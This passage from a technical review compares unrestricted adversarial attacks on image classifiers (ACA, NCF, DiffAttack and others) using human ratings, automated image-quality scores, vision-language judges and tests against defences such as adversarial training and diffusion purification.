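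| SAE | 1.98 | 5.1% |
| DiffAttack | 2.39 | 35.6% |
| cAdv | 2.59 | 17.7% |
| NCF | 2.72 | 16.7% |

The four classifiers got only 1.1% of the original photographs wrong. ACA's images transferred about four times as well as NCF's and looked less modified. This supports the ACA paper's claim that an attack's images can transfer better than its rivals' without looking less real, provided that the images still show what the original photographs showed.

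NCF's position near the bottom is surprising because it was the best of the earlier attacks in the ACA paper's comparison. That comparison used an ordinary classifier as the surrogate, whereas this one used a robust classifier, and NCF's images seem to have exploited weaknesses that the other four models mostly don't share.

For each attack, Fazlija and colleagues also correlated the number of classifiers an image fooled, out of four, with the image's average rating. The correlations were all small, from −0.16 for DiffAttack to 0.08 for cAdv. DiffAttack images that fooled more classifiers looked slightly more modified, and the confidence interval for that correlation excludes zero. The relationship was weaker or absent for the other attacks. Fazlija and colleagues infer that fooling several models and fooling people are largely separate goals.

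That inference is stronger than the data allow. In the ACA experiment, 50 people gave 2,500 ratings to 1,099 attacked images, about 2.3 per image, and NCF's images had fewer than two each. Averages of so few ratings are very noisy, and noise pushes a correlation towards zero. SAE and AdvPP had eight to ten ratings per image, but 92% of SAE's images and 76% of AdvPP's fooled none of the four classifiers, so transfer varied little between images.

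A seventh experiment, with 50 more raters, tested GA-DMI-FSA, an attack designed to transfer to a target it never has access to. Liu, Zhang and Zhang describe it in *Towards Transferable Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Minimum Changes*. The attack turns a photograph into a network's internal features, rescales the average and spread of each feature, and decodes the result, which alters colour and texture. Its successful images had an average rating of −0.52, compared with 0.49 for real photographs. The gap of 1.01 is the smallest of the seven, but still far outside the margin.

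GA-DMI-FSA also had the lowest success rate, fooling the robust model on 108 of the 2,966 photographs (3.6%). Adding it to the other six attacks raises the correlation between success and visibility to 0.82. The attacks are not fully comparable, because the other six had full access to the model.

### Studies that asked other questions

People may recognise the subject of an image and still suspect that the image was edited. Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2019) tested for both in *Fine-Grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*. Their attack uses StyleGAN, an image generator with two kinds of adjustable input. Style variables control features such as viewpoint, furniture and colour, while noise variables control fine detail. The attack generates a picture, then adjusts one kind of input in small steps until the classifier misclassifies it.

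Poursaeed and colleagues showed workers 4,800 of these images, half from each version of the attack, and asked them to choose a label from a list. The classes were ten kinds of scene, plus cars and cats. Three workers judged each image, and the majority vote was correct for 99.2% of the images. The figure was 99.7% when the attack changed the noise and 98.7% when it changed the style. In a few cases the style changes made the picture unrecognisable or led workers to the wrong label.

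This is the best label-preservation result of any study here, though the task was fairly easy. Telling a car from a cat is much easier than telling apart the many similar birds and dogs in ImageNet, where a modest change of shape can turn one class into another.

In the second test, workers said whether each picture was real or generated. They called 74.7% of the unattacked StyleGAN images real, compared with 74.3% of the noise-based attacks and 70.8% of the style-based ones. The attacks therefore reduced realism only slightly, but the baseline images were already artificial. Poursaeed and colleagues included 2,400 real photographs in the test but did not report how often workers called those real. The style-based attack, the freer of the two, did worse than the noise-based one on both tests, by 1.0 percentage points in the first and 3.5 in the second.

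Bhattad and colleagues asked 598 online workers to compare a real image with an attacked one and choose the more realistic. Each pair stayed on screen for three seconds. Workers chose the attacked image 47.6% of the time for the colour attack cAdv and 43.3% for the texture attack tAdv. A rate of 50% would mean they couldn't tell the difference. If people choose the real image whenever they notice the alteration and otherwise guess, they noticed it in about 5% of trials for cAdv and 13% for tAdv.

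Six years later, SCOOTER's raters found cAdv the second most obvious of six attacks. They had no time limit, knew which flaws to look for, and saw images made to fool a much more robust classifier. Any of these differences could explain the contrast, and no experiment has separated them. In their own study, Bhattad and colleagues found that versions of cAdv with larger colour changes looked slightly less realistic.

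The user study in *SemanticAdv* is weak evidence that harder targets make images look worse. Qiu and colleagues showed 77 people pairs of faces, one original and one attacked, and collected 2,620 judgements of which looked more reasonable. Participants chose the attacked face in 39.1% of trials, compared with 30.3% for CW, an attack that adds pixel noise. Those faces had to match another person's identity at a threshold strict enough to produce fewer than one false match in 10,000. When Qiu and colleagues relaxed this to one in 1,000, SemanticAdv's share rose to 45.4%. By the same rough calculation as before, people noticed the alteration in 22% of trials at the strict threshold and 9% at the looser one.

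Diff-PGD adds pixel noise to an image and passes the result through a diffusion model. *Diffusion-Based Adversarial Sample Generation for Improved Stealthiness and Controllability* reports a smaller test of this attack, a survey sent to 87 people. It showed ten photographs, each in three versions: untouched, attacked by ordinary projected gradient descent, and attacked by Diff-PGD. Participants could tick every version that looked realistic, and they ticked the Diff-PGD versions more often than those from the ordinary attack. Both attacks used a pixel limit of 16/255, so the survey is evidence that a diffusion model can hide pixel noise, but it did not test freer changes to colour or shape.

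Yuan and colleagues maintain that NCF transfers better without damaging image quality, but SCOOTER's raters disagreed, more strongly than for any other attack. The robust target may again be part of the reason. However, NCF recolours the whole image by design and keeps the version that is most effective against the surrogate, so some conspicuous colours are likely even against an ordinary model.

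### The 2021 ImageNet competition

*Unrestricted Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet Competition* (Chen, Mao and colleagues, 2021) describes a contest in which human judges chose the winning attacks. Contestants on a platform run by Alibaba altered ImageNet photographs to fool classifiers that they couldn't inspect. The organisers used a different 5,000 photographs for each of three stages. Computers scored the first two stages by combining the success rate with FID and LPIPS. For the third, the finalists handed over their programs, the organisers ran them on private photographs, and people judged the results.

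Five judges looked at each altered image beside its original. They voted on whether the meaning had changed, and they graded the quality on five levels. The final score was

Score = Σ Sₛ(x′) · S_q(x′) / 5, over all images x′ that fooled the classifier

Here Sₛ is 1 if the majority thought the meaning was unchanged and 0 otherwise, and S_q is the average quality grade. An image that fooled the classifier, kept its meaning and had an average grade of 4 earned 0.8 points. The maximum score for 5,000 images was 5,000 points.

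The winning team, Liu, Zhang and Zhang, scored 2,210. They define mean quality as the score divided by the product of 1,000 and the success rate, and theirs was 2.85. Their success rate must therefore have been about 77.5% (2,210 / (1,000 × 2.85)), and each successful image earned 0.57 points on average. This mean counts images that changed meaning as zero, so the rest must have averaged somewhat higher.

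The best images must have received a quality score of 5, although the competition report numbers the levels from best to worst. Its level 1 is an image basically the same as the original, and its level 5 is one in which people can barely identify the object. Used directly in the formula, those numbers would give a nearly ruined picture a full point and a nearly perfect one only 0.2. But Liu and colleagues equate S_q with a reward that falls as the change to the image grows, and they present their 2.85 as an improvement on the next-best 2.3. With 5 as the best score, 2.85 is just below the middle level, which the report describes as looking "so so".

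### How the winner chose the size of the change

Liu and colleagues started from the idea that some photographs need a larger change than others. A fixed pixel limit wastes quality on the easy ones and fails on the hard ones. Their method finds a limit for each photograph:

1. Divide the available classifiers into a training group and a validation group. In the competition each had eight models.
2. Craft an attack on the training group with a small limit, 4 on the pixel scale of 0 to 255.
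3. Measure how confident the validation group is in the correct label. If its confidence is below 1%, stop and keep the image.
4. Otherwise raise the limit to 6, then 8, 12, 16, 32 and finally 64, repeating the check each time.

The validation group stands in for the unknown target. The attack would soon fool the models it was tuned on, so checking against those would end the search too early.

In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues compared this procedure, which chooses a limit for each image, with the same attack at a fixed limit. With each version tuned for the best balance of success and size, choosing the limit per image raised the transfer rate from 63.9% to 69.4% and lowered the typical limit among successful images from about 8.7 to 7.4 on the pixel scale.

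The competition results also allow a comparison with two teams that used fixed pixel limits. Both reported their final success rates, so their mean quality follows from the formula:

| Team (final place) | Pixel limit | Final success | Mean quality | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvRandom, the winner (1st) | 4 to 64, chosen per image | 77.5% | 2.85 | 2,210 |
| Advers (4th) | 32 | 95.5% | 1.90 | 1,816 |
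| fangzheng00 (5th) | 16 | 78.4% | 2.30 | 1,805 |

The two teams with fixed limits illustrate the trade-off between success and image quality. Advers allowed twice as much change as the other and fooled the classifier far more often, but its lower image quality offset nearly all of that gain, and it finished 11 points ahead. The winner matched the success rate of fangzheng00 with noticeably better images. The teams also used different surrogates and search methods, so the choice of limit may not explain the whole difference.

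GoodAdv came second with 2,114 points, despite having the lowest first-stage success rate of the top five. Its rate was 46.1%, while the others ranged from 78.3% to 95.1%. Its attack changed the strengths of an image's fine and coarse patterns, putting most of the change into fine detail, which people notice less. It applied the same adjustment to all three colour channels to avoid visible colour shifts. Chen, Mao and colleagues credit its ranking to good visual quality.

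That explanation may be incomplete. Liu and colleagues imply that 2.3 was the second-best mean quality in the final. If so, GoodAdv's was no higher, and the team must have fooled the classifier on at least 92% of images to score 2,114 points. That would be double its success rate in the first stage, and its second place would owe as much to that increase as to quality.

None of the top five teams recoloured objects, bent shapes or used a generative model, although the rules allowed all three. Fazlija and colleagues point out that the winning entry doesn't count as an unrestricted attack under their definition, because it limits the change to each pixel.

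The scoring helps to explain why. Judges compared each image with its original, so they were grading fidelity more than photorealism. A convincing photograph of the same object in new colours would probably have lost points. The computer scores in the earlier stages also penalised distance from the original. Those scores picked half of the finalists directly and the shortlist for the other half. The Advers team tried many kinds of attack in the first stage and settled on pixel noise because it earned a higher computer score, so freer attacks may have dropped out before any judge saw them.

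## Automated scores of image quality

Human studies such as SCOOTER are expensive, while a program can score thousands of images for almost nothing. When Fazlija and colleagues reviewed the literature on unrestricted attacks, they found that many papers reported automated scores but no human ratings. No-reference scores rate an image on its own, full-reference scores compare it with the original photograph, and distribution scores compare one set of images with another. The attack that scores best often depends on which kind of score is used.

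### What each kind of score measures

The no-reference scores NIMA, MUSIQ, HyperIQA and TReS come from neural networks trained to predict people's ratings of photographs. The scores depend on which ratings were used for training. In AVA, a common training set, people rated photographs for beauty, while in KonIQ-10K, another common set, they rated general quality. A no-reference score can reflect blur, noise or garish colour, but not a change of subject, because it doesn't use the original image. Collins and colleagues point out that it also doesn't measure whether an image would fit into ImageNet.

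LPIPS, the most common full-reference score here, compares the activations of a neural network on two images. *Optical Flow for Video Super-Resolution* (2022) gives the formula, which in slightly simpler notation is

LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/(HₗWₗ)) Σ ‖wₗ ⊙ (fₗ(x) − fₗ(x′))‖², with the inner sum over all positions in layer l

Here fₗ(x) is the list of activations at one position, scaled to length 1, Hₗ and Wₗ are the height and width of the layer, and wₗ holds a weight for each activation. If a position has activations (0.6, 0.8) in the original and (0.8, 0.6) in the altered image, with weights 1 and 0.5, the weighted differences are −0.2 and 0.1. The position contributes the sum of their squares, 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05. LPIPS averages these contributions over each layer and adds up the averages.

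Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric*, fitted the weights of LPIPS to 484,000 human judgements. For most of these, people saw a 64 by 64 pixel patch and two distorted versions of it, and chose the version closer to the original. Zhang and colleagues used small patches partly to keep the meaning of the picture from influencing the choice. LPIPS is therefore a weak test of whether an altered picture of a goldfinch still shows a goldfinch. TOPIQ, a newer full-reference score, does use the content of the picture to determine which distortions matter most.

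Distribution scores usually rely on the Fréchet distance. A network turns every image into a list of features, and the program computes the mean μ and covariance matrix A of the features in one set, and the mean ν and covariance matrix B in the other. The distance is

FD = ‖μ − ν‖² + Tr(A + B − 2(AB)^(1/2))

where Tr adds up the diagonal of a matrix. With a single feature, this reduces to the squared difference in means plus the squared difference in standard deviations. If real photographs have mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and attacked images have 0.3 and 1.2, the distance is 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.13. FID is this distance with features from the Inception network. It doesn't match images with their originals, so an attack that turned every goldfinch into a house finch and every house finch into a goldfinch might hardly change it.

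Small sets of images inflate FID. Suppose each of Inception's 2,048 features has variance 1 and the attacked images follow the same distribution as the real ones. The sample mean of n images still differs from the true mean by an average squared distance of 2,048/n. That adds about 2.05 to the score for 1,000 images and 0.04 for 50,000, and errors in the covariance add more. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists. *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) shows that the bias also depends on the generator, so using equal numbers of images does not make a comparison fair. It proposes extrapolating the score to an infinite number of images. *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (2026) still describes the bias as substantial, especially with many features.

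The choice of network matters too. Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics*, collected 207,000 answers from more than 1,000 people on whether single images were real or generated, covering 41 generative models. People most often mistook diffusion models' images for real ones on three of the four image collections, but GANs often had a better FID. Stein and colleagues attributed much of this disagreement to Inception, which was trained to sort photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes and concentrates on whatever object it recognises. On pictures of people, it typically relied on features outside the face. Replacing Inception with DINOv2, a network trained without labels, resolved the disagreement with human judges. With the same network, the Fréchet distance and an alternative formula, the kernel distance, ranked the models almost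 identically.

Another worry is that Inception is itself an ImageNet classifier, so an attack might shift its features without changing how a picture looks. The re-run by Pan and colleagues shows little sign of this, since attacks crafted on Inception-v3 had no higher FID overall than the same attacks crafted on other models.

### Three verdicts on ACA

If an attack turns a snapshot of a red fire engine into a sharp, well-lit picture of a yellow one, a no-reference score may rise, the LPIPS distance will be large, and FID may hardly change. ACA's results are much like this.

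Chen and colleagues scored their images and those of eight earlier attacks with no-reference scores, where higher is better:

| Images | NIMA | HyperIQA | MUSIQ (AVA) | MUSIQ (KonIQ) | TReS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original photographs | 5.15 | 0.667 | 4.07 | 52.66 | 82.01 |
| Inversion, no attack | 5.15 | 0.672 | 4.08 | 52.55 | 81.80 |
| ACA | 5.54 | 0.691 | 4.37 | 56.08 | 85.11 |
| ColorFool | 5.24 | 0.662 | 4.05 | 52.27 | 78.54 |
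| ACE | 5.12 | 0.648 | 3.96 | 50.49 | 77.25 |
| ReColorAdv | 5.07 | 0.668 | 3.97 | 51.08 | 80.32 |
| SAE | 5.05 | 0.597 | 3.79 | 47.24 | 71.88 |
| cAdv | 4.97 | 0.623 | 3.87 | 48.32 | 75.12 |
| NCF | 4.96 | 0.634 | 3.87 | 50.33 | 74.10 |
| ADef | 4.89 | 0.608 | 3.89 | 47.39 | 72.10 |
| tAdv | 4.83 | 0.525 | 3.78 | 44.71 | 67.07 |

ACA came first on all five scores and beat the untouched photographs on every one. (Chen and colleagues say that ColorFool's quality is also equal to or higher than that of the originals, but it was higher only on NIMA.)

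The LPIPS scores show the opposite. In the re-run by Pan and colleagues, ACA scored between 0.378 and 0.390, depending on the surrogate, while the other diffusion attacks scored between about 0.13 and 0.21. The comparison is slightly unfair because one of those attacks, Pan and colleagues' own IDATA, minimises LPIPS directly. But DiffAttack doesn't, and its LPIPS never exceeded 0.139.

With ResNet-50 as the surrogate, ACA had an FID of 76.6, which was worse than DiffAttack's 62.6 but better than the 85.3 and 97.9 of the pixel-limited attacks DI-FGSM and PI-FGSM. The unaltered photographs scored 57.8. As a set, ACA's images were therefore closer to real photographs than those of the two pixel-limited attacks, even though they were much further from their own originals, with more than twice the LPIPS. ACA had a better FID than PI-FGSM with all four surrogates, but a better FID than DI-FGSM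 only with ResNet-50.

ACA's lead also depends on which no-reference scores a study uses. Collins and colleagues used TReS, NIQE and BRISQUE, and found that DiffAttack and AdvDiff often scored best. They attribute this to the small changes those attacks make to already clean images. Their own attack, NatADiff, beat ACA on NIQE and BRISQUE but did slightly worse on TReS.

### How an image can outscore a photograph

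Chen and colleagues argue that ACA scores highly because the natural-image manifold keeps the images photorealistic, because Stable Diffusion produces very high-quality pictures, and because the scorers were trained on collections containing professionally edited photographs. According to the last explanation, ACA's changes resemble retouching, which the scorers learned to rate highly.

In the inversion row of their table, reproducing a photograph with Stable Diffusion left its scores almost unchanged, so using a good generator is not enough to raise the scores. Inversion is tuned to copy the original, including any poor lighting. The scores rose only when the attack altered the noise, which lets the picture drift from the original towards the polished images that Stable Diffusion usually makes. If this explanation is right, ACA's high NIMA and high LPIPS both result from this drift.

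Aesthetic taste explains the results on AVA better than those on KonIQ. *Lost in Read-out* (2026) reports that people's ratings in KonIQ correlate clearly with sharpness (0.60) but hardly at all with colourfulness (−0.02). ACA's lead on the KonIQ version of MUSIQ may therefore come more from sharp detail than from beauty.

A picture can be crisp and attractive and still look artificial. SCOOTER's raters judged ACA's images to be far more modified than real photographs. This does not strictly contradict the table, because the raters answered a different question and saw images made to fool a more robust classifier. But Chen and colleagues say an ideal attack should be imperceptible and photorealistic, and a score on which altered images do better than untouched photographs is poor evidence of either quality.

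Scorers are neural networks too, and can be fooled in the same way as classifiers. *Do Underwater Image Quality Metrics Agree with Human Perception?* (2026) took raw underwater photographs and changed each pixel by at most 2/255 to raise their scores. In all 150 scenes, and for all five scorers attacked, the altered photograph outscored the enhanced version that people liked best. The effect partly transferred to MUSIQ. After an attack of up to 8/255 on another scorer, the altered photograph beat the best enhancement on MUSIQ in 61% of scenes, compared with 33% before the attack. ACA was not designed to fool MUSIQ, but images that transfer well between classifiers might also affect scorers with similar networks.

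*Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* reports nine scores from all three families to address such problems. This makes it harder for an attack to look good by exploiting a single score, but someone still has to decide what to conclude when the scores disagree.

### The scores compared with human ratings

Fazlija and colleagues calculated eight scores for the images in their study, using DINOv2 for every score that needs features. They then combined the scores with a Borda count, which gives the best of the six attacks on each score five points and the worst none. The table starts with the attack that people found most convincing. The success rates determine the number of images for each attack.

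| Attack | Images | Fréchet distance (lower is better) | Kernel distance (lower is better) | TOPIQ (higher is better) | Combined points | Negative ratings from GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPP | 241 | 1,865 | 0.049 | 0.359 | 17 | 29.5% |
| ACA | 1,270 | 793 | 0.235 | 0.278 | 11 | 61.4% |
| SAE | 422 | 1,329 | 0.041 | 0.458 | 21 | 89.1% |
| DiffAttack | 1,341 | 696 | 0.408 | 0.391 | 21 | 88.7% |
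| cAdv | 914 | 548 | 0.074 | 0.299 | 19 | 90.2% |
| NCF | 2,735 | 147 | 0.067 | 0.346 | 31 | 94.7% |

The combined ranking is nearly the reverse of the human one. NCF came first with 31 points although people found its images the least convincing, and the two attacks that people found most convincing came last. Fazlija and colleagues conclude that researchers can't depend on objective scores alone.

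Part of the reversal probably comes from the unequal numbers of images. The Fréchet distance was lowest for the largest set and highest for the two smallest, as expected from the bias described above. The kernel distance can be estimated without that bias, and it ranks SAE and AdvPP first instead of last. Stein and colleagues found that the two distances gave almost the same ranking when every model supplied the same number of images, so the large disagreement here suggests an effect of sample size. Correcting for sample size would not make the scores reliable, however, because the kernel distance still ranks NCF above ACA and DiffAttack.

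The choice of scores also favoured NCF, which earned 20 of its 31 points by coming first on the Fréchet distance, precision, recall and coverage. Recall and coverage measure how much of the real photographs' variety remains in the attacked set. An attack that succeeds on 92% of the photographs and leaves every shape in place scores well on both, even if it turns the images red.

A second test compared 15 full-reference scores with the average human rating of each image. TOPIQ agreed best with the ratings, and was the best or nearly the best score for four of the six attacks. Its correlation with the ratings was 0.46 for SAE and 0.27 for DiffAttack, but only 0.14 for ACA, 0.13 for NCF, 0.10 for AdvPP and −0.06 for cAdv.

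The small number of ratings per image can explain some of the low figures for NCF and ACA, but not for AdvPP, whose images had several times as many ratings. TOPIQ also compares each image with its original, whereas the raters judged each image on its own. A faithful copy of an odd-looking photograph would score well on TOPIQ but might still look fake to a rater.

Similarly, *Benchmarking the Alignment of Data-Quality Metrics, Human Judgment and Land-Cover Segmentation Performance* (2026) reports that FID, LPIPS and SSIM scores for satellite images respond consistently to severe damage such as added noise, but do not necessarily capture the finer features that people use to judge realism. Unrestricted attacks mostly avoid severe damage, so they produce the kind of images on which these scores are least reliable.

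### Vision-language models as judges

Fazlija and colleagues also gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that accepts images, much the same instructions as their human raters. It rated one image at a time on the same scale. It gave positive ratings to 95.8% of the real photographs and negative ratings to 94.7% of NCF's images. Its rate of negative ratings puts the six attacks in the same order as the human ratings, except that SAE and DiffAttack, which were almost level, are swapped. None of the scores in the table matches the human order as closely.

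GPT-4o scored the subtler attacks too highly. It gave AdvPP's images an average of +0.50, while people gave them −0.52. Fazlija and colleagues suggest using GPT-4o as a preliminary screen, which costs at most about $5 per attack. A negative result is informative because GPT-4o rarely gives one to real photographs, but images from an attack that passes may still look modified to people.

On some other tasks, more recent models agree with people almost as closely as people agree with each other. In *VIF-Bench* (2026), which tests how well image generators follow visual instructions, GPT-5's ratings of 168 images had a rank correlation of 0.75 with human ratings, compared with 0.78 between people. *Harnessing Vision-Language Models for Perceptual Quality Assessment and Autonomous Content Adjustment* (2026) tested models on virtual objects inserted into real scenes. The best correlation with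 human judgments was 0.83 for whether an object was in a plausible place, but only 0.61 for whether its shadow looked real.

Automated scores are least reliable on small visual flaws, which often give an attacked image away. *ImagenWorld* (2026) found that its model judge agreed with people about as well as people agreed with one another on whether a picture fitted its prompt, but penalised unreadable text and glitches at edges too little. DiffAttack garbles text, and AdvPP deforms backgrounds. *Lost in Read-out* identifies another bias, which could favour ACA's polished images. Compared with people, the five models it tested gave too much credit for colourfulness and too little for sharpness, and four also overrated generally attractive pictures. Correcting the models' output stage removed most of the difference between their answers and a more accurate reading of their internal activations.

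Using several models as judges doesn't guarantee a reliable answer. *Scalable Evaluation of the Realism of Synthetic Environmental Augmentations in Images* (2026) used GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini as a jury, and their agreement beyond chance was between 0.37 and 0.69, where 1 is perfect. It did not compare their verdicts with human judgements. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), correlations with human judgements of contrast ranged from 0.14 to 0.86 across six models, though each correlation is based on only seven data points.

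Researchers can remove some errors by changing how they ask the question. *VLIC* (2025) shows a model an original and two reconstructions and asks which is closer to the original, on a scale from −5 to 5. It then repeats the question with the reconstructions swapped and combines the answers. If the model's answer is always 3 points in favor of whichever reconstruction comes first, the two answers cancel. This procedure would suit a test of fidelity, but a test of imperceptibility would have to show each image on its own, as SCOOTER did.

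None of these newer studies tested unrestricted attacks, so it is unknown whether current models would detect what GPT-4o missed in AdvPP's images. This would be easy to check because Fazlija and colleagues have published their images and human ratings. At the price they paid for GPT-4o, rating all 6,924 attacked images would cost about $11.

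## Tests on defended and multimodal models

Diffusion attacks often get past defences built to stop small pixel noise. ACA lost almost none of its success in its designers' own test of eleven defences. In direct attacks on a robust classifier, however, the colour attack NCF succeeded more than twice as often as ACA. Small pixel changes can also get through a purifier if the attacker prepares for it.

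### How the two main defences work

In adversarial training, developers choose the classifier's weights θ to solve

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(F_θ(x + δ), y) ]

In adversarial training, the inner problem is the attack, a search for the pixel change δ that raises the loss most. The outer problem is to lower the loss on the images the attack finds. This method suits pixel noise because a single limit ε covers every change the developers want to resist, and a few gradient steps usually find a damaging one. An unrestricted attack ignores that limit. If a wall's red value falls from 0.8 to 0.5, the change is about 77/255, or 19 times a training limit of 4/255.

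Purification cleans each image before it reaches the unmodified classifier. DiffPure, a widely tested version, adds random noise to the image and removes it with a diffusion model. As with the latents described earlier, the noising step multiplies the image by √αₜ and adds noise with a standard deviation of √(1−αₜ). Suppose αₜ is 0.8 and pixel values run from −1 to 1, as they usually do in diffusion models. A pixel change of 4/255 is 0.031 on that scale and shrinks to 0.028, while the added noise has a standard deviation of 0.45, about 16 times as much. The diffusion model then rebuilds the image from what photographs usually contain, which doesn't include the attacker's pattern.

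Changes made by a diffusion model may survive for the same reason. Suppose an attack shifts the colour of a 50 by 50 pixel patch by 0.3. The shift shrinks to 0.27, but the noise averaged over 2,500 pixels is only about 0.009, so the new colour is still obvious. If the patch also looks like part of a real photograph, the purifier will tend to keep it, because it has learned to reproduce such patches.

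### ACA against eleven defences

Chen and colleagues crafted images on the vision transformer ViT-B and sent them to eleven defended systems. Six systems process the image before an adversarially trained Inception-v3 sees it, using methods such as JPEG compression, random resizing and DiffPure. Three are adversarially trained networks of the Inception family, and two are ResNets trained to rely less on texture. The table gives the percentage of images misclassified:

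| Attack | Average of eleven defences | Adversarially trained Inception-v3 | Same network with DiffPure |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | 6.8 | 15.4 |
| ReColorAdv | 13.7 | 11.1 | 20.0 |
| cAdv | 20.1 | 19.9 | 32.9 |
| SAE | 30.4 | 25.7 | 39.8 |
| NCF | 31.2 | 27.4 | 39.6 |
| ACA | 58.1 | 59.8 | 63.7 |

ACA led the best earlier attack by 26.9 points. (The paper's abstract gives ACA's smallest lead as 16.8 points, which doesn't match the table.) ACA's average on the defended systems was almost the same as the 58.7% it reached on undefended classifiers with the same surrogate, while cAdv, SAE and NCF did four to six points worse on the defended systems.

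DiffPure raised the classifier's error rate in every row. On untouched photographs, the rate rose from 6.8% to 15.4%, because rebuilding an image can also destroy details the classifier needs. Chen and colleagues say that DiffPure lowers confidence in the correct class. With the errors on untouched photographs subtracted, DiffPure reduced ACA's effect from 53.0 to 48.3 points but increased NCF's from 20.6 to 24.2. This correction is rough, since some photographs may fail for both reasons.

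Training a ResNet to rely less on texture gave it little protection against colour changes. SAE fooled the shape-trained ResNet on 49.6% of images, compared with 49.7% for an ordinary ResNet-50. SAE leaves outlines in place, so a network that recognised objects mainly by shape, as people do, should have resisted it much better.

Many of these defences date from around 2017. Several come from a competition that year, and the adversarially trained Inception networks, from about the same time, were trained on noise made in a single gradient step. Chen and colleagues also checked realism only with no-reference quality scores, so some of ACA's successes may be images whose subject had changed, and a defence should not restore the original label for those.

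### What purification removes

In their 2026 IDATA paper, Pan and colleagues crafted adversarial images on Mixer-B, one of their two MLP-Mixers, and tested them on the same network with purifiers placed in front of it. They also tested the images on four adversarially trained Inception-type networks.

| Attack | Mixer-B, no purifier | Change with DiffPure | Remaining success | Four adversarially trained networks |
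|---|---|---|---|---|
| DI-FGSM | 100.0% | −52.4 | 47.6% | 29.5% |
| PI-FGSM | 100.0% | −41.5 | 58.5% | 21.0% |
| ReColorAdv | 97.8% | −47.8 | 50.0% | 26.3% |
| cAdv | 100.0% | −39.2 | 60.8% | 31.7% |
| DiffAttack | 83.1% | −13.9 | 69.2% | 47.5% |
| ACA | 92.5% | −15.8 | 76.7% | 61.0% |
| IDATA | 96.4% | −6.8 | 89.6% | 62.8% |

The attacks differed in a similar way when tested against three other purifiers. On average, the four purifiers cut attack success rates by 50.1 percentage points for DI-FGSM, 34.0 for cAdv, 15.7 for ACA and 6.2 for IDATA.

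The size of the change, at least as measured by LPIPS, doesn't explain the split. ACA's images were nearly three times as far from their originals as DiffAttack's, but the two attacks lost about the same amount. IDATA lost the least, although its LPIPS stayed below 0.14, compared with about 0.20 for both colour attacks.

ReColorAdv applies one colour rule to the whole picture but lost nearly as much effectiveness as pixel noise, so covering large areas smoothly is not enough either. Its changes are small, and its optimiser may tune them to details of one classifier, in which case even a slight change to the image could undo the attack. IDATA alters only coarse features of a diffusion latent, so it avoids both fine detail and colours that are unlikely under a diffusion model. Pan and colleagues attribute its robustness to these coarse changes and to its search through many denoising steps,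 but they did not repeat the purifier test with each part removed.

DiffPure seems to help here and hurt in Chen and colleagues' test because only Pan and colleagues' images were tested on the network they were made for. Before purification, those images fool that network almost every time, and purification can undo the part of the attack that works only there. Chen and colleagues' images had already transferred to a different network, so little of their remaining success depended on details specific to the original one.

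The remaining success rates somewhat overstate the attacks' effect. Mixer-B misclassified 17.5% of the photographs before any attack, and the comparison doesn't include results for unattacked photographs after purification. Pan and colleagues measured realism with LPIPS and FID, without human raters.

### Pixel noise that survives a purifier

None of these attackers planned for a purifier. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* tested one who does, using an attack called PGDTransfer. The attacker runs projected gradient descent through a purifier and a classifier together. Since a purifier adds different noise each time, the attack averages the loss over K runs:

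J(x′) = (1/K) · Σ L(F(x′; ωₖ), y)

Here F is the combined system and ωₖ is the random noise in run k. The attack takes 40 steps, with five runs at each, and changes no pixel value by more than 4/255. Computing gradients through all of DiffPure's steps would take a lot of computation, so the attack uses a substitute that removes the noise in three steps.

The researchers also sent the images through eight other purifiers: simple blurring filters, JPEG compression, DiffPure and four newer diffusion methods, including some from 2025. The attack succeeded 80.4% of the time on average, although the attacker had never used any of them. The attack's typical LPIPS was about 0.026, a fifth of IDATA's. No people rated the images, so the only evidence that the changes are hard to see is the pixel limit and the LPIPS score.

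The researchers looked for a weakness shared by different purifiers by adding random noise to a picture and recording which pixels still varied after purification. These exposed pixels were in similar regions for different purifiers, though stronger purifiers left fewer of them. An attack that works on the exposed regions of one purifier can therefore work on the others.

The attacker had a large advantage because the surrogate and the targets used the same ResNet-50 classifier behind the purifier. At a limit of 4/255, the best of seven pixel attacks transferred between ordinary classifiers only 14.3% of the time. The experiment suggests that an attack doesn't need large or natural-looking changes to survive purification, but it doesn't show that tiny changes can succeed when both the purifier and the classifier are unknown.

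### Direct attacks on robust classifiers

More recent robust classifiers resist small pixel noise far better than ordinary ones. The same study attacked four of them directly with projected gradient descent, again with a limit of 4/255. The attack fooled a ResNet-50 from 2020 on 32.2% of images, two vision transformers from 2022 on 42.0% and 32.4%, and a ConvNeXt from 2025 on 14.2%. Images made to fool one of these classifiers fooled the others 5.8% of the time on average.

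The ACA, IDATA and SCOOTER studies did not test any unrestricted attack on that ConvNeXt. The closest test is in SCOOTER, where Fazlija and colleagues attacked a ResNet-50 that had been the most robust of its kind on a public leaderboard for changes of up to 4/255. NCF fooled it on 92.2% of photographs and ACA on 42.8%, whereas ACA did better than NCF in Chen and colleagues' defence test.

One difference is that the attacks in SCOOTER could use the robust classifier itself, whereas Chen and colleagues crafted all their adversarial images on ViT-B. NCF makes full use of this access by trying hundreds of colour schemes on the classifier, while ACA takes only ten steps. Such a wide search can find weaknesses that other models don't share, which is consistent with the poor transfer of NCF's images in SCOOTER.

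NCF and ACA also differ in how much they can change an image. NCF can recolour it drastically, whereas ACA's noise limit and distance penalty keep its changes smaller. With its looser limit, NCF beat ACA in a direct attack, even though NCF changes only colour and ACA changes three attributes.

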